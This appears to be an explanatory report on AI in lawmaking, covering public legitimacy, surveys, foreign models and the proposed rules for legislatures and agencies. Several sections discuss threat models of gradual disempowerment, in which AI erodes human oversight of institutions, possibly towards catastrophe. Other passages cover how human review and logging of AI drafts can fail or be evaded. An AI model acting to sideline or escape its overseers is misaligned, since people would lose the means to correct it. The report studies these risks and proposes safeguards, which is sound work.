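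A law can also match public opinion and still lack legitimacy. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, distinguish between a policy's results, the fairness and openness of the procedure, and citizens' chance to have a say. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70 per cent of voters want 60 days' notice, and a minister enacts it without a vote. Most voters get the rule they wanted, but the other 30 per cent never had a chance to persuade them. Nobody can be sure that the majority would have kept its view after hearing from a landlord who had waited months for rent.

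### Can the public shape the model?

One way to involve people again is to have AI help them deliberate. Researchers at Google DeepMind described such a system in 2024, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement that does best under a voting rule, the members criticise it, and the model revises it. In experiments in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

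This approach is more promising than asking a model to guess what people think, because real people supply the opinions and can reject the result. Its weakness for lawmaking is that people agree most easily on general statements. Landlords and tenants might all endorse "tenants deserve fair notice", which is where the aide started. To be useful to a drafter, the group would have to discuss who bears the burden of proof, and probably hear from a housing lawyer first.

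The public seems to want such tools as an aid rather than a source of law. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 38 per cent said AI should help find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5 per cent would make the result the basis for new policy or rules.

Another method is to let the public write the guidelines that a developer trains its model to follow. In 2023 CIP and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. That model showed less bias about social groups than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable, which shows that the method is practical. But a principle such as "be impartial" is too general to settle whether a landlord should pay $500, and 1,000 Americans don't represent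 voters in Brazil. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that any model that matches public opinion perfectly will reproduce the public's prejudices.

Both methods work better for a particular law than for a model in general. A parliament could recruit 100 residents at random, have them debate the open questions in the eviction bill, and give the sponsor their conclusions along with the draft. The sponsor would still decide these questions, but would at least know they exist.

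### Do citizens want AI to make laws?

*AI to draft legislation?*, from IE University, repeats a widely quoted finding by the university's researchers in 2021 that 51 per cent of Europeans would support replacing members of parliament with algorithms. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) describes the proposal more exactly as reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. Some people may have liked the idea of fewer parliamentarians much more than the idea of giving their seats to an algorithm. Opinion also varied widely between countries. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69 per cent were against the idea in Britain, 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, when few people had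 used anything like it.

In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues asked separately about support for AI as help and as a replacement. The table shows average support from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| | AI helps parliamentarians decide better | AI or robots decide for politicians |
|---|---|---|
| UK (990 people) | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan (2,117 people) | 2.48 | 2.21 |

When asked about AI replacing politicians, nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible answer, and almost half did so when asked about AI helping them. People who trusted their government were more willing to let its politicians use AI for help. This is awkward for Britain, where only 29 per cent trust the government to use AI accurately and fairly, according to a 2025 survey reported by Stokel-Walker.

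CIP's results help explain why competence alone does not persuade people. About 37 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Yet even on the assumption that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed with the reason that "we humans are the ones affected". The respondents were online volunteers, two-thirds of them under 35. Pickering and colleagues found that older people were generally more sceptical, so the wider public may be even less willing to let AI decide.

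None of these surveys covered the most common case, in which a model writes the first draft for an aide and a legislator signs it. People who accept "help" may be imagining a research tool rather than a draft that decides who bears the burden of proof. Researchers would learn more by showing respondents the eviction request and the resulting bill, then asking who they think wrote the law.

### Models from abroad

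Most countries that use AI for legislation, including Brazil, depend at least partly on foreign companies, whose models may bring foreign values with them. The primer reports that models tend to show an ideology similar to their developers'. But in Barmettler's questionnaire, models from China, the United States and three other countries answered Swiss policy questions so similarly that their origin made no measurable difference.

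The two findings are compatible if the models differ only on particular subjects. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes one Chinese model as close to the Western majority on economic and social questions but distinctive on geopolitics. The primer adds that Chinese models refuse political topics more often. A Swiss ministry might therefore get much the same eviction bill from a Chinese model as from an American one, but it should not expect that for a bill on sanctions or foreign investment.

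An AI system's ignorance of the country it drafts for may be a bigger problem than its ideology. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six American models to write the official justifications for 15 Romanian legislative proposals and compared them with the real ones. The models did best on laws that carry out European Union directives, which follow a common pattern. They did worst on proposals with purely local motives, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution, where they invented plausible reasons. The sample is small and an AI model did the scoring, but the result makes sense, since a model can't draw on a local motive that its training text never mentions.

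A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 per cent of the referendums, but the model from Mistral, a French company, did so on only half. Mistral's model answered yes on 17 per cent of the referendums in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly, although it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. A parliament that works in a small language therefore can't rely on tests run in English.

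A foreign supplier can also change its model without asking the government. The primer reports that companies have altered how their models handle politically sensitive topics without announcing it. If that happened halfway through a legislative session, two eviction bills from the same office could reflect different defaults without anyone knowing why. If the developer allows it, a government can prevent this by downloading the model and running a fixed copy on its own computers, which also keeps its drafts in the country. The copy would still contain whatever the developer trained into it, so the government would need to test it in its own language and on its own laws.

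## Could elected officials lose real power while keeping their formal powers?

Every British bill still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and ministers and Parliament decide what becomes law. Elected legislators could end up in a similar position if they kept voting on bills they no longer understood and could not change.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people in general could lose power in a similar way. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work on which they depend. It does not require AI systems to seize power or want it. The paper covers the economy, culture and the state, and warns that the process could end in human extinction. Legislatures are a small part of what it covers, but their work is public enough for observers to compare each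 step of the argument with what is happening.

### The argument, applied to a legislature

Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on their cooperation. Elections are the visible check on government, but a state also needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and obey most laws without coercion. Legislators depend on people too. A committee chair who wants to abolish tenants' right to appeal against eviction needs a lawyer to draft the bill, an analyst to estimate its cost and officials to carry it out. Any of them can object, resign or call a reporter.

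Kulveit and colleagues support this step with evidence from states that rely on oil income, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Political scientists dispute how strong this effect is. Norway already had strong elected institutions when it found oil, and it stayed democratic, so established legislatures may be sturdier than the theory implies.

The next step in the argument is that governments need people less when they use AI. If a model drafts the eviction bill, the chair no longer has to persuade a reluctant lawyer. The evidence for this is partial, because legislatures and agencies that use AI for such work usually still have staff who can object. The larger claim, that states will stop depending on taxpayers, is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that workers have received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century.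 That share would have to fall a long way before a government could ignore the people who earn it.

Competition puts pressure on legislatures and their members to hand over more work to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. A legislature cannot go out of business, but it does compete with the executive branch, and the House of Representatives adopted chatbots quickly partly because the executive branch was doing so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For example, an aide who thinks through every amendment might file two in the time a colleague with a chatbot files twenty. But nobody has shown that the members who delegate most gain the most influence, and voters might prefer a member who refuses to delegate.

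Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. A growing AI company can lobby for lighter rules and use the resulting profit to lobby again. Attempts to reverse one loss can also worsen another. Suppose AI takes many jobs and the legislature supports the unemployed by taxing AI companies. Many citizens then depend on the state without funding it, and the legislature depends on a few companies for its revenue and perhaps for the models that analyse the tax.

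Part of this loop already exists. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Meta spent $26 million on US lobbying in a year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, though not all of it was on AI. The most speculative part of the argument is that the loop will continue until people cannot reverse it.

### Experts leave and nobody replaces them

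For much of the postwar period, a House lawyer named Ward Hussey was the main drafter of US tax law. According to TaxProf Blog, members and staff would first settle a policy in plain language. Hussey then questioned the staff about its consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began requiring legislative text before it discussed a bill, so the wording could come before anyone had settled the policy. The blog suggests that AI drafting may be the end point of this loss of skill, because a chatbot can turn an idea into a bill without any such conversation.

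An office can lose its remaining experts without deciding to. Suppose a state's drafting office has 20 lawyers and two leave each year, but it hires only one replacement because AI now writes the first drafts. After ten years it has 10 lawyers. Output may have risen throughout, so nobody complains. Young lawyers may also avoid legislative drafting because they expect AI to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If the AI vendor then doubles its price, the office cannot quickly go back to writing its own first drafts, because new drafters need years of practice.

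The US House's drafting office has so far gained lawyers rather than lost them, although their average experience has fallen. The risk of losing expertise is greater in a small legislature, where one retirement can remove the only expert on water law.

### Only AI can explain the bill

AI may also make laws harder to read. Legislators who distrust a president write more detailed laws to leave the president's agencies less discretion, and AI makes that detail easier to write. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) cites a study of US laws enacted between 1993 and 2014. The study measured complexity by how precisely each law divided responsibility among agencies and officials. Major laws passed under divided government were 65 per cent more complex than those passed when one party controlled both branches.

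Suppose a member receives a 900-page housing bill on Tuesday and has to vote on Thursday. She asks a chatbot what the bill does, and the answer omits a clause that ends boiler inspections. She can still vote against the bill, but she cannot try to remove a clause she has never heard of. Automation bias makes her less likely to look further.

Legislators have long voted on bills they had not read, relying on colleagues and committee staff whom they could question and who would suffer for misleading them. A chatbot is a good supplement to those people. But if those people leave, a legislator has to check one model's summary with another model, and may be unable to judge which is right when the two disagree.

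### The executive outpaces the legislature

AI could also move power from legislators to a president. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes five ways this could happen in the United States: emergencies, automated enforcement, mass persuasion, secret national security systems and tighter control of the bureaucracy. Tighter control of the bureaucracy matters most for regulations. Today, thousands of officials with their own views interpret a president's wishes, but AI could apply those wishes to every draft in every agency.

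Those officials are also one of Congress's main sources of information. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* notes that leaks and whistleblowers exposed the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An analyst who knows that a repeal of boiler inspections leaves out the accident data can tell a congressional committee, but a model drafting the repeal won't alert the committee unless someone has designed it to.

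Congress could also lose power if AI speeds up agencies more than the committees that oversee them. Suppose agencies issue 200 important rules a year and committees can examine 50 of them closely, or 25 per cent. If AI lets agencies issue 400 and committees examine 80, the committees review more rules than before but only 20 per cent of the total. An agency with authority under an existing statute can also issue a rule without asking Congress, whereas Congress has to act to stop it. A resolution to overturn a rule must pass both chambers, and the President can veto it.

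This loss of power is still a forecast, since the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules in 30 days has produced only one reported draft. It would also occur mainly in systems with a separately elected president. In Britain the government usually already has a majority in the House of Commons, so faster drafting would mostly reduce how much the opposition and ordinary members can examine.

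### A few companies supply every office

Two of the four chatbots that the US House allows, ChatGPT and Copilot, are built on OpenAI's models. Specialised software can spread just as widely. McQue reports that FiscalNote, which sells a tool that tracks bills, helps to draft them and predicts whether they will pass, claims clients in all three branches of the federal government. The company has not disclosed which public bodies use the tool, so a committee and the agency it oversees could be relying on the same forecast without knowing it.

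A company that supplies the same AI model to an agency and the committee overseeing it can have influence without a political plan. If the model underestimates the cost of housing rules, both the agency and the committee will be too optimistic, and neither will correct the other. One of the company's customers may also put pressure on it. Lawfare's reasons for concern include government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards. A legislature should worry if the executive it oversees can threaten the company that runs its software.

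### Legislatures were already weak

In all these routes, the legislature starts out with real power. The opposing case is that many legislatures had already lost much of their power, and that AI could help them regain it.

Saksa reported in Roll Call that the House had 8,831 staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, committee staff, who are generally the House's subject experts, fell from more than 2,000 to 1,170. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* describes a shift of staff from committees to members' personal offices, which also have to answer constituents' mail.

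Congress also gave up a source of technical advice when it abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in a drive for smaller government. The office, which Congress created in 1972, produced about 750 reports over 23 years and cost $22 million a year at the end. Transformer reports that Congress now gets such advice from company briefings and lobbyists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has built a science team of more than 100 people, which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls "better than nothing".

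GAO itself may shrink. In June 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by nearly 49 per cent, according to the R Street Institute. Congress evidently did not adopt that cut, because the budget was still about $812 million the following spring. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) reports that the committee voted in May 2026 to cut the budget by $200 million.

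In December 2025 testimony to the Committee on House Administration, Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, argued that AI could strengthen Congress. She said Congress's work is growing, partly because the Supreme Court no longer lets judges defer to agencies when a statute is ambiguous. Citing a 2017 article, she said staff at Congress's research, audit and budget offices had fallen by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s. She proposed Congress.ai, a publicly governed model trained on statutes, debates and official reports. It could help staff draft bills, find inconsistencies, forecast a bill's effects and detect lobbyists' influence on amendments. She warned that without its own tools, Congress would face well-funded interests that already have them.

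Other legislatures have started to build such tools. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has a system that compares bills and analyses whether they are constitutional. Brazil's Ulysses matches bills with experts and flags conflicting amendments. Either system could make a member less dependent on the executive's lawyers.

Most of Noveck's examples concern public input rather than drafting. St. Louis asked residents how to spend a $250 million legal settlement, and more than 16,000 took part. AI grouped their ideas and linked each group to the original comments, and a previously contentious bill passed. Collecting ideas is not enough, however. Madrid enacted only one of the more than 28,000 proposals that residents submitted to its online platform in seven years.

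Schneier and Sanders add that AI could move power towards the legislature. They expect one AI tool to help an office about as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. A Congress that can write detailed statutes leaves fewer decisions to agencies. Lawfare predicts the opposite, because a president can direct AI towards a single goal while Congress has to agree on one. Both effects could occur, but the shift towards the president looks stronger in the United States, because members of Congress still have to accept a compromise even if AI can draft it in minutes.

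Those who disagree are right to compare AI-assisted legislatures with today's understaffed ones rather than with an ideal one. But their argument works only if legislatures add AI to their existing staff instead of replacing staff with it. A committee that gives AI to its six analysts can examine more rules, but if it keeps only two of them, it may examine as many rules as before and miss the cases in which the AI is wrong. Kosar points out that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes, so their decline was a choice, and cheap software makes further cuts easier.

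### Would officials let it happen?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes published on the Alignment Forum, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only in versions where AI fails to do what people want or a few people end up in charge. It argues that leaders with formal power could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and then change course. The notes estimate that well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

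Defenders reply that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax service still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how much it collects. AI that serves "the government" may likewise serve the institution's interests while the people at the top merely sign what it drafts. Critics answer that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament fought Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and it later replaced James II.

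The history supports the critics on one point. When legislators lose power, a rival usually takes it and people notice. But if power ends up with a president and the heads of a few AI companies, hundreds of elected members will have lost their influence, even though some humans are still in charge.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people may keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. Similarly, when legislators tie pensions to inflation, pensions rise as they intended even though they do not control the statisticians who calculate the rate. This works because legislators can look up the method, see the result and change the law. The same conditions would have to hold for AI that drafts or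 adjusts a statute.

Another objection is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out protest, political movements and open conflict, any of which could stop or reverse the trend. Recent events in lawmaking support him. Employees exposed the Transportation Department's drafting plan, and people who had worked with the House's lawyers complained about AI-written bills.

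Kulveit and colleagues expect this process to become harder to resist because it also weakens people's means of correcting it. In both of these cases, people close to the work recognised the problem and told reporters. If AI replaces such people, fewer will be in a position to recognise similar problems.

A parliament could try to protect elected officials' power by legally requiring a human to approve every regulation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that binding laws move the problem to whoever enforces them. If officials approve 3,000 rules a year by clicking a button and an AI auditor certifies that they reviewed each one, the law protects them only if the auditor works in the officials' interest. This objection is much weaker as long as human judges and auditors can still question officials about a rule.

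It also matters whether a loss can be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes limited influence at a given time from permanent loss, in which people have no realistic way to restore their influence. A legislature with an empty drafting office has limited influence, but it could rebuild the office over several years, just as Congress could revive a technology office for perhaps $100 million a year, according to an estimate in Transformer. The loss would become permanent only if legislators could no longer find the money, the votes or anyone able to train the new staff. Permanent loss is therefore unlikely in the near term, but there is still reason to act early, because rebuilding is easiest while some of the experts are still there.

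### Did AI take the power, or did another person?

Suppose an agency ends boiler inspections that most legislators wanted to keep. If this happened because the President told every agency's AI to favour repeal, legislators lost power to the President. If it happened because a vendor changed its model to give less weight to safety rules, they lost power to the vendor. In both cases power shifted through AI, and a person or company could reverse the result.

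Power has passed to AI in a stricter sense if nobody chose the result and nobody can readily change it. For example, an agency's model might recommend a repeal, a committee's model might summarise it as routine, and officials might approve it because the two outputs agree. Each official could formally refuse, but none would know enough to do so.

A practical test of whether elected officials have lost real power is to ask who could have changed the outcome by deciding differently, and whether that person knew there was a decision to make. The remedy depends on the answer. If it was a president, courts and elections can restrain them. If it was a vendor, the legislature can replace it. If no one knew there was a decision to make, the legislature needs to once again have people who understand the work.

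### Four signs to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in policymaking, along with the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Complexity alone is a poor sign because divided government was making laws more complex long before AI. Four measurements inside an office would be a better guide to its officials' power. The last column of the table lists related data, but none of it measures these four things across a whole legislature.

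| What to measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation | Related data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI text that survives | Unrequested policy choices reach the final bill | Detailed instructions settled the choices first | In one experiment, writers edited AI versions 23% of the time |
| How often officials reject a recommendation | They accept bad advice as readily as good | The advice is nearly always good | SweetREX's spreadsheets recorded agreement and disagreement |
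| Whether work continues with AI switched off | Staff cannot produce sound text | Staff are slower but still capable | In one experiment, people who had adopted AI text later reasoned slightly worse without it |
| Who can explain a clause | Nobody can, without asking AI | The person who knew has left | Half of more than 50 sponsors knew they had sponsored a model bill |

An office should count how many of the AI draft's policy choices survive in the final text. Counting surviving words can mislead, because changing "may" to "shall" alters one word and the whole effect of a clause. If an AI draft of the eviction bill contains twelve choices that the sponsor did not request and eleven reach the final text, the sponsor has probably decided very little. The office has to keep the AI's draft to make this count. The British House of Commons does not even record whether its bill drafters use Copilot.

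Rejection rates are hard to interpret without a comparison, because an official who rejects 2 per cent of an AI system's recommendations may have excellent software or may not be reading them. Planting errors in some recommendations would show which, because an official who is reading will reject most of the flawed ones.

A legislature could test who can explain its laws by picking 20 clauses at random from recent acts and asking each sponsor's office why the clause is there and what the alternative was. The office would have to answer without using AI, and an outside lawyer would grade the answers. The survey of sponsors suggests that they explain even human-written laws poorly, so the legislature should repeat the test every year and compare the results with those from earlier years and with those for bills written without AI.

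Switching the AI system off is the most direct test of whether an office could take its work back. Suppose a drafting office completes 40 bills a week with AI and 15 without it. If the 15 are sound, AI has made the office faster without eroding its skill. If the number completed without AI falls to 12 the next year and 6 the year after with the same staff, they are losing that skill. An office could run the test for a week during a recess, when slow drafting does the least harm.

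## Which rules exist, and which would work?

A drafting office can change its own habits if it finds its staff losing their skills or passing clauses nobody can explain, but a legislature needs rules to change what other offices do. Most rules in force require human involvement but provide no good way to check for it. Proposals range from a label on AI-written text to a constitutional limit on AI's role in lawmaking.

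### The US Congress

The US House has had a binding AI policy for its members and staff since September 2024 (Committee on House Administration, *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy*, 2024). The policy sets out permitted and prohibited uses, sorts new uses by risk and comes up for review every year. House guidance forbids using AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalise legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In theory, staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines and prison.

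The ban on using AI to finalise legislation matters most for drafting. AI may help write a bill, but a person has to handle it last. An aide who corrects one comma in a chatbot's eviction bill has arguably complied, even if nobody has considered who should have to prove that an eviction notice arrived. Enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and many staff don't know the rules.

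The House does not require offices to disclose their use of AI in drafting and only suggests that they consider it. One of the five general guardrails that the Committee on House Administration (2024) published that spring calls for "considerations for disclosing" AI's part in legislative drafting. The committee set a good example in a footnote to the guardrails, which explains that people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool helped with clarity halfway through, and people did the later reviews.

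In February 2024 the House's chief administrative office stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus. Offices that wanted the tool had to buy it themselves, but they no longer had to report on their use. The administrative office hoped this would increase use. If it was right, even a light reporting duty discourages use.

Congress leaves many of the details to individual offices. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches, and her office does unannounced spot checks. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, bars AI from replacing human judgement on policy positions or votes. This addresses the real problem more directly than the House's rule about finalising, but it is harder to enforce because a supervisor can see who edited a file but not whether that person reached the judgement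 themselves.

Software can enforce some rules. The House's version of Copilot won't write criticism of politicians or parties, so nobody has to report a breach. But staff can get around this by opening another chatbot. One Republican aide built a database of his dealings with reporters in a personal Claude account, where the House has no such control.

### Parliaments elsewhere

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, published its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* in December 2024. Parliamentary staff helped to write the guidelines, which parliaments can choose whether to follow. The guidelines rest on five principles: human oversight, transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness. The IPU (2024) also advises parliaments to start with small pilot projects whose risks they can manage.

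The Inter-Parliamentary Union accepts drafting as a legitimate use of AI. Its *Use cases for AI in parliaments* includes plans for a bill drafting assistant, a tool for drafting amendments and a regulatory impact assistant. A parliament with no rules of its own can learn a lot from these plans. But the principle that AI should "augment, not replace" human decisions leaves unclear whether an aide may hand in a chatbot's first draft.

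Britain's Parliament has an AI guide for its members, one of many national approaches covered in the Parliament of South Africa's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Parliaments* (2026). A guide can teach members about the risks, but it is difficult to enforce because the House of Commons keeps no record of when its own bill drafters use Copilot.

### US federal agencies

The White House budget office tells federal agencies how to use AI. Its main memorandum on the subject, M-25-21 of April 2025, encourages agencies to use more AI, and Skerry criticises the memo for putting speed and innovation first. But it sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

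A regulation that ends boiler inspections certainly has such effects. But the agency can argue that the rule was based on the secretary's judgement and that the model only drafted it. Agencies must follow the memo, but people outside the government generally cannot sue over a breach.

Congress imposed a firmer duty in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires agencies to keep a public inventory of their current and planned AI uses. An inventory lists tools rather than the documents officials write with them, so an entry for a drafting assistant would not show which rules it had drafted. Agencies can also fail to list a tool, and the housing department's inventory leaves out SweetREX.

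### Does the EU AI Act cover legislative drafting?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 hardly touches legislative drafting. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to uses it lists as high-risk. Under justice and democracy, the list includes AI that helps courts interpret the law and apply it to facts, and AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. It does not include drafting bills or regulations. An AI system that helps a judge interpret a law may therefore face much stricter requirements than one that drafts the law.

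The Act also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most bills would qualify for that exception. The duty probably would not apply even to a bill that nobody had read, because a bill's purpose is to change the law rather than inform the public. It is more likely to apply to a parliament's AI-written summary of the bill.

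### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). As Krell described it, the amendment would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making and invalidate any law made in breach of that rule. It would not ban AI drafting outright, despite the headline, and legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws.

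The amendment needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber (54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators), and then voters must approve it. Krell chose this route partly because she wants voters to discuss AI's role.

She did not explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human decision-making. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona's House, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. Suppose a California legislator used it to help draft the definition of a deepfake, read the result, liked it and kept it. The legislator would say that she had made the decision, but a critic would say that she had approved the only option she saw. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that a law against using AI has to be precise about what it prohibits and for whom.

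The amendment's effect also depends on whether a vote by elected members counts as human decision-making. If it does, the amendment would invalidate almost nothing. If it does not, anyone who dislikes a law could sue to find out how its sponsor wrote it, and courts would have to examine what happened before the vote, which they normally refuse to do.

Invalidation also punishes the wrong people. If a court struck down an eviction law because an aide had relied on a chatbot, it would take protection away from tenants without penalizing the aide. A legislature could instead send the bill back to its sponsor before the vote, when correcting it harms nobody.

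### Public Citizen's proposals and the bills in Congress

Public Citizen, the consumer group that opposes all use of AI in rulemaking, also recommends safeguards because it expects agencies to use AI anyway. Under the safeguards in Skerry's May 2026 memo, agencies would disclose when and how they used AI in a rule, and which system. They would test systems before use and monitor them afterwards, have people verify the output, and publish reports comparing AI with human alternatives. They would also consult unions and give people a way to complain about AI-assisted decisions.

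The proposed comparison with human work would be especially useful because public debate about AI drafting has relied mostly on anecdotes and targets. Skerry predicts that properly checking the evidence behind an AI-written rule, including what is missing, would probably take longer than having experts assemble that evidence. She may well be right about a rule that depends on accident data, but not about a search for duplicated rules. An agency that published its hours and errors for both methods would show which tasks are worth delegating.

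Bills in Congress on AI in rulemaking have tended to encourage its use. The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, H.R. 67, would bring AI into agencies' reviews of existing rules and let agencies use it to assess mass comments. It would also let agency heads order a review of any regulation they choose. Public Citizen and the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards oppose the bill because they think it would encourage agencies to weaken rules rather than strengthen them. Senator Husted's bill for yearly AI searches of federal rules would also expand AI's role.

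Agencies could start with the simplest searches without waiting for either bill to pass. The Administrative Conference recommended in 2023 that they consider software for finding outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and wrong cross-references.

### Should legislatures have their own models?

Several proposals call for legislatures to depend less on commercial chatbots. Beth Noveck proposes Congress.ai, a publicly governed model. The IPU suggests that parliaments jointly develop an open-source drafting assistant, which could help those that cannot afford to build one alone. A small parliament could inspect the shared tool and keep using the same version. The tool would still need each country's own statutes, however, and a default built into it could affect many parliaments at once.

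Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, which trains congressional staff, urges Congress not to fund custom models through multi-year contracts, because commercial models improve so quickly that a custom one would be outdated on delivery. She also criticises the Library of Congress for planning a $5.4 million AI platform even though the Library says its research service cannot tolerate a single hallucination. No AI system can meet that standard, so the platform might go unused.

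Her objection is strongest against training a model from scratch. A legislature can get much of the benefit by owning the parts that last, such as a clean database of current law, a set of test bills and the instructions it gives to models. It could then use these with whichever model does best on its tests, and switch when a better one appears.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the main types of rule. The last column matters because the people who would have to comply often have a reason not to.

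| Rule | Failure it addresses | Can anyone check compliance? | Main cost | Who gains from evading it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI drafting | Text nobody thought through, lost skills | Hardly, since AI text can pass as human | Slower work, mostly for small offices | Anyone short of time |
| Disclosure | Hidden use | Only if a record or witness contradicts a denial | Minutes per document | Officials who expect criticism |
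| Record of prompts and drafts | Choices nobody can explain | Yes in official tools, no in private accounts | Less candour | Officials with an embarrassing prompt |
| Mandatory human review | Errors | A signature, yes, but not attention | Hours per draft | Managers with targets |
| Limits by degree of delegation | Silence that counts as approval | Yes for written procedures, no for habits | Some lost speed | Agencies that want volume |
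| Procurement terms | Unannounced model changes, missing logs | Yes, through contracts and tests | Slower purchases | Vendors, staff who want newer tools |
| Independent testing | Unknown error rates and defaults | Yes, if the results are public | $50,000 to $250,000 per agency in one proposal | Vendors and agencies with poor results |
| Funding for staff | Lost expertise | Yes, through budgets and staff numbers | The highest, and it recurs every year | Legislators who want savings |

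Rules are easiest to enforce when they govern something outsiders can see. A rule that officials must think about each clause would be hard to enforce because nobody can observe whether they did. An agency could instead ban AI instructions that make deletion the default, as SweetREX's did, since anyone with the instructions can check them. It could also require a written reason for every repeal, and prohibit direct final rules, which skip the usual comment process, for any repeal that began with an AI recommendation. The Federal Register shows which procedure an agency used, but outsiders would need the agency's records to find out whether a repeal began with an AI recommendation.

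A limit on the degree of delegation should therefore apply to a particular step. An aide who forwards a first draft unread can break a general rule like "No AI beyond degree 3" without anyone noticing. But the clerk can enforce the rule "No amendment goes onto the agenda unless a member moves it", which stops silence from counting as approval.

A legislature that supplies a chatbot can have it log each prompt and draft automatically, so keeping records takes staff no extra work. But staff may write less freely if a political opponent could read every half-formed idea. One compromise is to keep the logs confidential, let an auditor sample them, and publish only the final instructions and the choices that the AI added.

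Staff can avoid logs by using a private account, and slow approval of official tools gives them a reason to. In 2023 the Committee on House Administration discovered that vendors were adding AI to software the House had already approved, so staff could use AI without visiting a chatbot. The committee sensibly responded by using the purchasing process to keep track of AI, but Wilson reports that authorisation can take more than a year and that some applications get no formal answer. She asked Congress for $500,000 to hire reviewers and create a faster route for low-risk tools. Faster approval would also make the rules easier to follow, since aides with good official tools have less need for private ones.

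The two chambers could also agree on which tools to allow. The House allows Claude, but the Senate has not approved it, and AEI, a think tank, reports that this difference confuses staff. AEI also reports that the chambers' technology offices have given little training in using the tools.

Good procurement terms would require a vendor to announce changes to its model, let the customer keep a fixed version for a whole legislative session, and allow outside tests. Such terms can also serve a political purpose. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order against "ideological biases or social agendas" in the models agencies use. Public Citizen calls it a pretext for spreading Elon Musk's Grok through the government. Whatever the motive, an executive that decides which models count as neutral gains some influence over every draft those models produce, so a legislature should set its own terms.

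Independent testing costs little compared with the decisions that depend on it. Wilson proposes a $650,000 fund for eight agencies that support Congress, each of which would compare at least two AI products. The Congressional Budget Office would get $250,000 and the House's drafting office $50,000. People who do the substantive work would lead the tests, which matters because a lawyer who drafts tax bills is much more likely than a technician to notice a deduction that should be a credit. The results should be public so that agencies can't hide bad ones.

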